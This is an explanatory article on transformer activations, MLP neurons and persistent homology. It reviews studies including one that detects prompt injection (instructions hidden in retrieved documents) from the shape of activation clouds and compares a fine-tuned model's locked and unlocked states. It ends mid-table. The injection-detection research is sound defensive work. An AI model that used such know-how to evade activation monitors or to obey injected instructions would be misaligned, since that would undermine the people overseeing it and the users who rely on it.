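# Neuron-level information flow in transformers and the geometry of activations

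## Neurons, activation clouds and information flow

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers and computes a score for every token that could come next. The numbers inside the model are its activations. Researchers study them in two ways. Some collect the activations that thousands of inputs produce at one layer, treat each input as a point in space and measure the shape of the resulting cloud. Others examine individual neurons to find out what makes each one active and how the output changes when its activation changes.

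In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of six language models (3.8 to 70 billion parameters) on ordinary prompts with their activations on prompts in which an attacker had hidden instructions inside a retrieved document. They used persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which clusters and loops appear and disappear in a set of points. They applied it to clouds of inputs and, separately, to "neuron-level information flow". Both "neuron" and "information flow" have more than one meaning in this literature, so readers can easily mistake a result about one meaning for a result about another.

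### One token through one layer

The model uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector with D entries. D ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones, and is typically 4,096 in the models that Fay and colleagues studied. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum the "residual stream". They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers communicate.

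Write h(l) for the token's residual vector as it enters layer l. The layer consists of two blocks. The attention block comes first and brings in material from other positions in the text. Each of its heads computes how strongly the current token should draw on itself and on each earlier token, forms a weighted sum of their transformed residual vectors and adds the result to the current token's vector. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") follows, and works on the current token alone. In symbols:

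h_mid = h(l) + attention update

h(l+1) = h_mid + MLP update

The whole layer therefore computes h(l+1) = h(l) + update, where the update is the sum of the two contributions. Because each block only adds to the vector, what an early layer added stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units do this. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into the next-token scores, called logits.

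Modern models normalise the vector before each block, either by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (LayerNorm) or by only dividing by its root mean square (RMSNorm). The block uses the normalised copy, while the stream keeps the original vector. Distances and sizes can differ between the two, so an analyst who records "the activations at layer 12" has to specify which one they saved.

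### MLP neurons and residual coordinates

An MLP block contains thousands of small units that operate in parallel, and each of these MLP neurons reads, activates and writes. To read, it takes the dot product of the normalised residual vector with a fixed weight vector w_in, which gives a single number, large when the residual vector points strongly along w_in. To activate, it passes this number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. To write, it multiplies another fixed vector, w_out, by the activation and adds the product to the stream. The block's update is the sum of all these writes:

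MLP update = n₁·w_out,₁ + n₂·w_out,₂ + …

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the activations. Training sets w_in and w_out, and they stay the same for every input. Only the activations vary.

Most current models use a gated version. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron as having two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in. The neuron takes a dot product with each, giving x_gate and x_in, and its activation is

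n = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

Swish(x) is x multiplied by a sigmoid of x, so it stays close to x for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use this form, and Gemma models use a similar one. With x_gate = 2 and x_in = 3, the activation is about 5.3. If x_in is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts 5.3 times w_out from the stream. If x_gate is −10, the activation is close to zero unless x_in is very large in magnitude. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector, while a ReLU neuron can only add it. An analysis that looks only at large positive activations will miss the cases where a gated neuron subtracts.

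Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose w_in and w_out both point along a direction for the next token "review", and whose w_gate points along a direction for "a verb comes next". The neuron strengthens "review" in the residual stream only where a verb is likely. Across 12 models, they found that the median neuron in the early and middle layers writes in roughly the direction it reads, while in the late layers it tends to write against that direction.

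Some models, such as Phi-2 in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), have ungated neurons. Two Granite models in the same paper use a mixture of experts, which routes each token to a few of many smaller MLPs, called experts. A neuron has no activation for tokens that are not routed to its expert.

A residual coordinate is one of the D entries of the residual vector. Unlike an MLP neuron, it has no reading weights, no nonlinearity and no output vector. Its value is the sum of what every attention head and MLP neuron so far has added to that entry. Residual coordinate 17 runs through the entire model, so one can compare its value before and after a layer, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one layer, and neuron 17 of layer 5 has no particular relation to neuron 17 of layer 6. MLP neurons also outnumber residual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has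 four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the fairly small model Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons in all, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

Papers use "neuron" in a narrow and a broad sense. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity and calls the rest "units" or "dimensions". The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) counts each dimension of any layer's output as a neuron. Fay and colleagues use the broad sense, so the "neurons" in their analysis are residual coordinates.

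If the residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, every coordinate would hold a different number but the model would behave as before. In theory, then, single residual coordinates have no special meaning. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. For this reason, researchers say that MLP activations have a privileged basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, reports that the axes of real residual streams matter more than the theory predicts, so whether a given coordinate means anything has to be tested.

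### The data matrix

Both kinds of analysis can start from the same matrix. N inputs are run through the model, and one token's residual vector is taken from each input at a chosen layer. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per coordinate. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods that compare neural networks, defines a layer's representation this way. Fay and colleagues used the last token of each prompt, on the grounds that its vector summarizes how the model has processed the whole input. They sampled 4,096 prompts at a time, which makes each matrix square for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The same construction works for MLP activations, with one column per neuron.

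In a cloud analysis, the researcher treats each row as a point and studies how the inputs lie relative to each other, such as which are close, whether they form clusters, and how many directions they spread along. In a neuron analysis, the researcher examines the columns, for example to find which inputs give column 17 a high value.

The two views are connected, since the squared distance between two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the squared difference in that column. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) makes the corresponding point for the brain: how each neuron responds to stimuli determines the distances between the response patterns. It doesn't work in reverse. Take three inputs and two coordinates, with rows A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (2, 2). The first column is high for A and C and zero for B, and one might be tempted to name it after whatever A and C share.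 Now rotate all three points by 45 degrees:

| Input | Original row | Rotated row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| B | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| C | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

The distances are still 2.83 from A to B and 2 from C to either. But the first column now separates A from B and is zero for C. Any measurement that depends only on distances, including persistent homology, gives the same result for both versions, so it cannot be used to identify which columns separate the points.

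### Three meanings of information flow

When a paper reports on information flow, it may have measured change between layers, causal effect on the output, or statistical dependence in bits.

The change between layers is the difference between h(l) and h(l+1), computed for the whole vector or for each coordinate. Fay and colleagues measure flow in this sense by plotting, for a single input, each residual coordinate's value at one layer against its value at the next. Coordinates that the layer barely altered fall near the diagonal.

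Researchers measure an activation's causal effect by changing it, running the rest of the model and observing the output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the activations of chosen neurons with their averages over a dataset and measure how much this changes the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is" after sentence openings such as "The parents".

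Mutual information, or dependence in bits, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. If half the texts in a sample are French and half are English, a neuron that is active on all the French texts and none of the English ones carries one bit of information about the language in its on-off state. A neuron active on half the texts in each language carries none.

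A result in one of these senses does not establish a result in another. An MLP block that added the same large vector to every token would change many coordinates but carry no information about the input. The French-detecting neuron carries its full bit even if no later layer uses the direction it writes to, and in that case switching it off has no effect. A neuron with the same activation on every input carries zero bits about anything, and replacing that activation with its average changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, may shift every prediction, because the later layers were trained with that constant contribution present. A claim about causal effect therefore needs to state what replaced the activation.

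### Superposition and the move to learned directions

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text, which makes them harder to analyse. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in small artificial networks. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. It kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present together, but began to store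 the others as well when each feature was rarely present.

A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five feature directions are evenly spaced in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is on with strength 1. The reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are on, each has a reading of only 0.19, so the same step removes both. The direction between them has a reading of 0.62 and survives, even though its feature is off. The scheme is therefore useful only if such inputs are rare. It also makes both axes of the plane respond to several features, as polysemantic neurons do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

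Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that features can also lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can identify the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

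All this persuaded many researchers to stop treating neurons as the basic unit and to learn better directions from data. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, which leaves most of them at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions, and found the directions much easier to interpret than the neurons. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to approximate an MLP block's mapping from input to output. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders. *A Mechanistic Investigation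 of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the set as covering every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons can form circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. These features are a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they generally account for about half or more of all feature activations. They are also the ones that reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start.

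Learned directions still have some advantages over neurons. About three quarters of the time, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that fired on a given common two-word phrase, but they almost never found a neuron that did. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less so across their full range. An analyst who labels a neuron from its top twenty examples therefore sees only the activations that are easiest to interpret.

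## Measuring the shape of an activation cloud

Every measure of shape starts from the data matrix, which has one row per input. An analyst filling this matrix must choose which token position and layer to read, how many inputs to use, and whether to normalise the vectors. Published studies differ on all four choices, which is enough to make their results disagree.

### Choosing the points

Studies of whole prompts usually take the vector at the last token, the only position that can draw on the entire text. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses this vector to follow prompts through the layers of four models. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow four models through fine-tuning. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer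 Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) mostly averages over all positions instead. Averaging makes each prompt's point less sensitive to the final word, but it can also hide real differences. When Malhotra and colleagues pooled the final 16 tokens of each prompt, the differences between models fine-tuned for different aims largely disappeared.

Measurements at the last token can be misleading in the earliest layers. Before the first layer, a token's vector usually depends only on which token it is. If a chat format ends every prompt with the same marker, all the points coincide and the cloud has no shape. The points separate only as attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the spread always grows somewhat over the first layers, whatever the prompts contain.

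A cloud can also consist of all the tokens of a single prompt. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed seven shape descriptors from such clouds and used them to recognise questions that have no single valid answer. Averaged over eight models, the method's macro-F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that weights each class equally) was 78.6%, against 75.5% for the strongest competing methods. These descriptors measure how the tokens of one question lie relative to each other, so they can't be compared with descriptors of a cloud in which each point is a different prompt.

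One can measure every layer, as Gardinazzi and colleagues did, or a few at regular intervals. Malhotra and colleagues used five evenly spaced layers and based most of their results on the fourth. An analyst who picks the layer with the largest difference and then tests that difference on the same prompts will overstate it, so the layer should be chosen in advance or on separate prompts.

The number of inputs affects almost every measure, because more points in the same region are closer to their neighbours. Clouds should therefore contain the same number of points when they are compared. Computing time limits how large that number can be. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) reports that the time needed to find loops grows with the sixth power of the number of points, so doubling the cloud can take 64 times as long.

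Researchers get around this by drawing subsamples, but subsamples that overlap are not independent. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 160 prompts from a pool of 250, so any two share about 102 prompts on average. Treating the 64 results as independent observations greatly inflated the significance levels, so they averaged the results into a single value per cloud before testing anything. Gardinazzi and colleagues had enough data to divide 8,000 prompts into 16 non-overlapping subsets of 500.

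Some ways of normalising an activation cloud change its shape. Dividing the whole cloud by its diameter changes only the units, but dividing each vector by its own length changes the shape. For example, the point (1, 0) is 9 away from (10, 0) and 1.41 away from (0, 1). After each vector is scaled to unit length, the first two points coincide and (0, 1) is 1.41 from both. If vector length carries information about the input, this scaling removes that information. Standardising each coordinate to the same variance stretches the axes by different amounts, so the result depends on which axes the model uses.

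### Participation ratio

The simplest measure of dimension asks how evenly the cloud spreads over its directions. Subtract the mean vector from every row and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

With eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. The cloud extends in three directions, but 80% of its variance lies along one of them. Three equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of 3.

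A small sample lowers the participation ratio. For a perfectly round Gaussian cloud in D dimensions, N points give roughly ND/(N + D) instead of the true value D. With D = 4,096, a sample of 4,096 prompts gives about 2,048 and a sample of 250 gives about 236. The bias is much smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance, but comparing two clouds still requires the same N for both.

The participation ratio counts only straight directions. For points spread evenly around a circle, the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues and the ratio is 2, even though the angle alone is enough to locate each point.

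### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

A measure can give 1 for the circle only if it uses small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly straight. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2018) introduced TwoNN, the most widely used estimator of this kind. For each point, it needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

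The ratio r₂/r₁ depends on dimension because volume does. Draw a ball around a point, just large enough to reach the second neighbour. It contains one other point, the nearest neighbour, and if density is uniform at this scale, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. In d dimensions, a ball with a radius μ times smaller has μ^d times less volume. Hence

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

In one dimension, half of all ratios exceed 2. In 20 dimensions, half exceed only 1.035, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/d, and the estimate is the inverse of the observed average:

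d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Suppose four points have ratios 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.1. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69 and 0.10, which sum to 1.38. Dividing the number of points by this sum gives 4/1.38, or about 2.9.

Many papers use a line fit instead. Hadfield (2026) describes the method in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*. It sorts the ratios, lets F be the fraction of ratios up to each one, plots −ln(1 − F) against the logarithm of the ratio, and takes the slope of the best line through the origin. The largest ratio must be left out because it has F = 1, which makes −ln(1 − F) infinite. On the same four ratios, the fit gives about 3.5. The two estimates converge as the sample grows, but neither is reliable with four points, since the standard error of the first is about d/√N.

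*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) states that the TwoNN derivation assumes constant density out to the second neighbour. TwoNN uses only two neighbours mainly to keep that region as small as possible. But in high-dimensional space, even the nearest neighbours are far away. Hadfield found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data of known dimension, and noted that this seems to be common knowledge. Facco and colleagues examined data with uneven density and curvature only up to dimension 20.

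Noise can instead make the estimate too high. Points might lie near a flat sheet, with a little random scatter in 50 other directions. If the nearest neighbours are closer together than the scatter is wide, TwoNN measures the scatter rather than the sheet. One check is to discard half the points at random, then half of the rest, and recompute the estimate each time. The remaining neighbours are farther apart, so an estimate that falls sharply was probably picking up noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, get the same effect by using ratios of distances to more remote neighbours, and report that this is more robust to noise than TwoNN.

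TwoNN and the participation ratio can change independently. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations during reasoning stayed at about 20 to 25 across subject areas and model sizes, while the global dimension varied widely. A paper that reports "the dimension" of a layer should therefore specify which measure it used.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology can detect whether the points form clusters or rings, which neither dimension estimate can do. It usually uses the Vietoris–Rips construction, which draws an edge between every two points that are at most a distance ε apart and fills in the triangle wherever three points are all connected to each other. As ε increases from zero, the method records when clusters merge and when loops open and close.

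At ε = 0, every point is its own cluster, so every 0-bar starts at zero. Whenever an edge joins two separate clusters, one 0-bar ends. N distinct points therefore give N − 1 finite 0-bars, plus one that never ends, for the cluster that remains. A 1-bar starts when edges close a ring that no triangles fill, and ends when triangles fill it.

The four corners of a unit square stay separate until ε = 1, when all four sides appear. The four clusters merge into one, so three 0-bars end there. The sides also form a loop, whose bar starts at 1. At ε = √2, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the loop ends. Total persistence is 3 for those three 0-bars and √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for the loop.

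Some papers define ε as the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points. This halves every value of ε, so the loop would last from 0.5 to 0.71. The ratio of the end to the start is 1.41 under both conventions.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the lengths of the finite 0-bars are exactly the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the network of smallest total length that connects all the points. The 0-bars therefore contain less information than the word "topology" suggests. The lengths match because the standard algorithm for building the tree goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps each one that joins two separate parts, and these are the same edges that end 0-bars.

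The average 0-bar is therefore the average spacing between neighbouring points along the tree. It doubles if every activation doubles, and shrinks if ten times as many prompts fall in the same region. It can also be the same for clouds with very different shapes. For example, six points on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 form two clusters, and their tree has four edges of 0.1 and one of 4.8, for an average of 1.04. Six evenly spaced points from 0 to 5.2 have the same average but no clusters, because all five edges are 1.04.

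Separating these cases requires the distribution of bar lengths, though here the longest bar is enough (4.8 against 1.04). Another common summary is persistence entropy, which divides each bar's length by the total to get a share p, then sums −p ln p over all bars. Five equal bars have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, while the clustered line has 0.38. Malhotra and colleagues adopted 41 summary numbers from Fay and colleagues: 19 for the 0-bars, 21 for the 1-bars and the ratio between the two counts.

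### How noise hides loops

Theorems guarantee that small movements of the points change the barcode in persistent homology only slightly, which is why the method has a reputation for tolerating noise. But in high dimensions, a little noise in every coordinate adds up to a large movement, so the theorems don't rule out a large change in the barcode.

Damrich and colleagues demonstrated this with a circle of radius 1. They sampled 1,000 points from it, placed them in a space of up to 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Their detection score compares the longest-lasting loop with the second longest-lasting, and is zero if no loop lasts until at least 1.25 times the scale at which it started. In 50 dimensions, the score reached zero at σ ≈ 0.2. With σ held at 0.25, the method failed to detect the circle in about 30 or more dimensions.

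The distance that noise puts between points explains both thresholds. Noise alone separates two points by a typical distance of σ√(2D), which is 2.0 for σ = 0.2 and D = 50, and 1.9 for σ = 0.25 and D = 30. The circle's diameter is 2, so the loop disappears roughly when noise separates neighbours on the circle by as much as the circle itself separates opposite points. No single coordinate looks especially noisy, and the popular plotting methods t-SNE and UMAP still display the ring. In two dimensions, the loop disappears for a different reason: noise fills the middle of the circle with points.

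*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a fixed number of points as the dimension D grows, with independent noise of variance ν in each coordinate. The error in the 0-bars grows in proportion to √(νD). Each loop's start and end move ever farther from their true values, while the gap between them stays bounded. A loop that should run from 1 to 5 might run from 101 to 102, among many accidental loops of similar length.

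As a remedy, Hiraoka and colleagues project the data onto its main principal directions and rescale them, which provably limits the error. Damrich and colleagues object that this requires knowing the true dimension in advance, and they found that it performed worse than their own method. Their method connects each point to its nearest neighbours and replaces straight-line distance with a measure of how easily a random walk on this network gets from one point to another. Nearest neighbours remain informative even when all distances are similar, and a single false link has little influence because the walk can take many routes. The method recovered both the noisy circle and the cell-division cycles in gene-expression data, but it needs densely sampled data, and the analyst has to choose the number of neighbours.

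Activations contain no measurement error, because a model computes the same vector each time it reads the same input. Noise here means variation unrelated to the structure of interest, such as differences in topic or wording. This variation is not equal in every direction, although the theorems assume it is, and the participation ratio (PR) gives an idea of how much it hides the structure. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of √(2/PR) times its mean. This is about 115% of the mean at a PR of 1.5 but only 10% at a PR of 200, which leaves little contrast between near and far points and makes a loop hard to detect.

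A barcode therefore needs a baseline. Malhotra and colleagues computed one from a round Gaussian cloud with the same dimension and number of points as their activation cloud, and found about 238 loops in this pure noise. The entropy of the noise's 0-bars was about 5.07, close to the values from fine-tuned models. A cloud of 160 points has 159 finite 0-bars, and their entropy can be at most ln 159 ≈ 5.07. So the 0-bars of the fine-tuned models are nearly equal in length, and their entropy has little room to vary. A stricter baseline would be a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the activations. Any feature that also appears in that baseline follows from the spread of the activations and needs no topological explanation.

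### What changes from layer to layer

The first studies of transformers tracked intrinsic dimension. According to Gardinazzi and colleagues, the main finding of *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) is that intrinsic dimension spikes in the middle layers, at the same point that abstract information about the input emerges. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports a phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models on three datasets. The representations in this phase are the first that transfer well to other tasks, and they can predict the corresponding representations in other models. Models that reach the phase earlier tend to be better at language modelling, but this correlation across a handful of models does not show whether high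 dimension contributes to performance.

Hadfield reports the opposite trend, with dimension decreasing through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled DeepSeek model. Hadfield used a different measure and started from the cloud of token embeddings, which already fills many directions. A cloud of last tokens can start as a few distinct points, in which case it has to expand first. The choice of starting point alone may explain some of the disagreement.

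Measuring each layer separately also doesn't show whether the same prompts stay together. Two layers can have identical barcodes even if every prompt has changed its neighbours. Gardinazzi and colleagues addressed this with zigzag persistence, in which the bars run over layers instead of distances. At each layer, they connected every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Between adjacent layers, they inserted the part both share, so that the algorithm could match loops from one layer to the next. Suppose four prompts form a ring at layer 10, with no shortcuts across it. If the ring stays intact through layer 12 and loses a link at layer 13, its bar covers layers 10 to 12. The bars don't change if the whole cloud grows with depth, because they depend only on which prompts are neighbours.

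They applied this to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which have 32 layers each, using film reviews, general text, mathematics and code. In the early layers, many loops appear and soon vanish, so prompts are changing neighbours quickly. Loops from the middle layers last longest. The arrangement then changes only slightly until the last two or three layers, where it breaks up again as the model prepares its output. The pattern was similar in all four models.

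To find out whether the phases matter for performance, the researchers deleted blocks of five layers at different depths. Deleting early layers reduced accuracy on the reasoning benchmark Winogrande almost to chance. Deleting a block after the middle had little effect, while deleting the last few layers lowered accuracy again. This is causal evidence about the layers, but it doesn't show that the loops themselves are responsible. Zigzag persistence had mixed success against simpler similarity measures as a guide to which layers can be removed. On the knowledge test MMLU, pruned Mistral had 53.2% accuracy with zigzag persistence and 38.2% with the simpler measures. Pruned Llama 2 had 37.4% with zigzag persistence and 44.0% with the simpler measures, and for Llama 3 the two were equal.

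Pandey and colleagues followed individual prompts instead of their neighbourhoods. They measured the length of the path formed by a prompt's vectors at successive layers, and the angle between one layer's update and the next. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for multi-step reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for simple variations in wording. They also compared the vectors for ambiguous words such as "bank" in two contexts, and found that the two begin to diverge about a fifth of the way through the network.

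I would not build on these numbers without a replication, a cautious reader might add, and there are specific reasons.

The caption to the ambiguous-word plot mentions "mock data" and a 6.5-fold separation. The text reports a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2, but the distances it quotes (0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end) give a ratio of 6.1. Each type of prompt has only 30 examples, and reasoning prompts differ from the others in form as well as difficulty. Pandey and colleagues stress that the results are observational.

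### What changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues kept the prompts fixed while they fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B on responses that human raters had preferred as helpful, on responses they had preferred as harmless, or on a mixture of both. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. During the first 50 steps, they saved the model every 5 steps, computed its barcodes and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much the loops' barcode had changed since the previous save. This distance is the smallest total change needed to turn one barcode into the other by shifting, adding and removing bars.

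Most of the movement came early, peaking around steps 15 to 20 in Gemma and steps 5 to 10 in the two larger models. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, the first third of the window contained significantly more of the movement than when the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints. Repeat runs of three of the models with different random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

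Simpler statistics, such as the shift of the cloud's centre and its total variance, show the same early burst but not the long tail. In Gemma they were back to their baseline by about step 35, while the loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that persistent homology adds information. It may, but a random cloud of this size has hundreds of accidental loops, and the Wasserstein distance includes any reshuffling among them.

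The evidence that different training aims produce differently shaped activation clouds is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the early window, with three runs per aim, the aims were statistically indistinguishable (p between 0.92 and 0.998). At the end of training, some loop statistics differed by one to two standard deviations, but with only one run per aim, no permutation test is possible, because swapping the labels of three single runs leaves the total distance between them unchanged. The three aims moved the summary numbers in much the same direction and differed mainly in how far.

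Fine-tuning lowered the 0-bar entropy in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. Phi-3 was the only such model in the sample, so the opposite result could come from its earlier tuning or from its other differences. The base models' refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 2 to 3% throughout, which the researchers interpret as internal change without visible change in behaviour. They used 60 prompts, so this rate amounts to one or two refusals. The change in next-token probabilities, a finer measure, peaked at the same checkpoint as the loops or one checkpoint later.

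### Rotating and relabelling the axes

Rotating the points A, B and C by 45 degrees left their distances unchanged, and the same is true of any rotation in any number of dimensions. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity, and replace every vector x in the cloud with Qx. For any two points,

|Qx − Qy|² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = |x − y|²

Rotating the activations doesn't change TwoNN estimates, Vietoris–Rips barcodes or nearest-neighbour networks, because they depend only on distances. The participation ratio doesn't change either, because a rotation Q turns the covariance matrix C into QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Zigzag persistence stays the same even if each layer is rotated differently. The path lengths and turning angles of Pandey and colleagues compare vectors from different layers, so they are preserved only if every layer has the same rotation.

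Relabelling the axes is a special case. If residual coordinates 17 and 3,000 traded places in every vector, all the results would stay exactly the same. This is desirable in a measure of dimension, and Hadfield lists rotation invariance among the properties any sensible estimator should have. Standardising each coordinate beforehand breaks rotation invariance but not invariance under relabelling, and the output is still a number or a barcode for the whole cloud.

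A barcode can't be used to identify which neurons changed the shape of a cloud of MLP activations, even though these activations have a privileged basis. If a new loop appears in the barcode when prompts contain hidden instructions, the cause could be two neurons whose activations together trace a circle, or slight changes spread over thousands of neurons.

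## Comparing each coordinate across layers

To study individual coordinates as well as whole clouds, Fay and colleagues added a second analysis in which each point is a residual coordinate instead of a prompt. They call this the local analysis, and they call the analysis of prompt-cloud barcodes the global analysis.

They used both analyses to compare ordinary prompts with injected ones, and the global analysis to compare a fine-tuned model in its locked and unlocked states. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they conclude that the two analyses give converging evidence of "topological compression". The global results support part of that conclusion, but the local results are about something else.

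### Prompt clouds in six models

The six models are Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, LLaMA3 8B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi3-medium (14 billion) and LLaMA3 70B. Fay and colleagues took last-token vectors at layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 from more than 62,000 prompts. At each layer they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 ordinary prompts and 64 of 4,096 injected prompts, and computed a Vietoris–Rips barcode for each subsample. *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a longer preprint of the study, reports that each barcode took about 37 seconds and 2 GB of GPU memory, and that all six models took roughly five hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs.

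They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers. Thirty-five come from applying seven statistics (mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and the three quartiles) to five quantities: the end of the 0-bars, and the start, end, length and start-to-end ratio of the 1-bars. The other six are the total persistence, the number of bars and the persistence entropy, each computed for 0-bars and for 1-bars. Malhotra and colleagues also use 41 numbers but divide them differently between 0-bars and 1-bars, so the two lists are not interchangeable.

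Many of the 41 numbers rise and fall together. To avoid counting the same information several times, Fay and colleagues discarded any number that had a correlation above 0.5 with one they had already kept. In Mistral, this left four to nine numbers per layer. The average end of the 0-bars, which is roughly the spacing between neighbouring prompts, was kept at every layer. It represents a large block of correlated statistics, including some that describe loops.

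A logistic regression on the remaining numbers separated the two kinds of subsample perfectly in all six models. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Wider spacing and fewer loops pushed the prediction from "ordinary" towards "injected".

Fay and colleagues define topological compression by three changes: the spacing between prompts grows, the number of loops falls, and the remaining loops last longer on average. The name is confusing because injected prompts lie farther apart than ordinary ones. "Compression" refers to the drop in the number of separate structures in the cloud.

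### How much of the signature is scale

The preprint's appendix has the average differences for each layer. In Mistral, the loops of the injected clouds compare with those of the ordinary clouds as follows:

| Layer | Change in average start | Change in average length | Change in number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 |
| 8 | +0.03 | +0.0002 | −119 |
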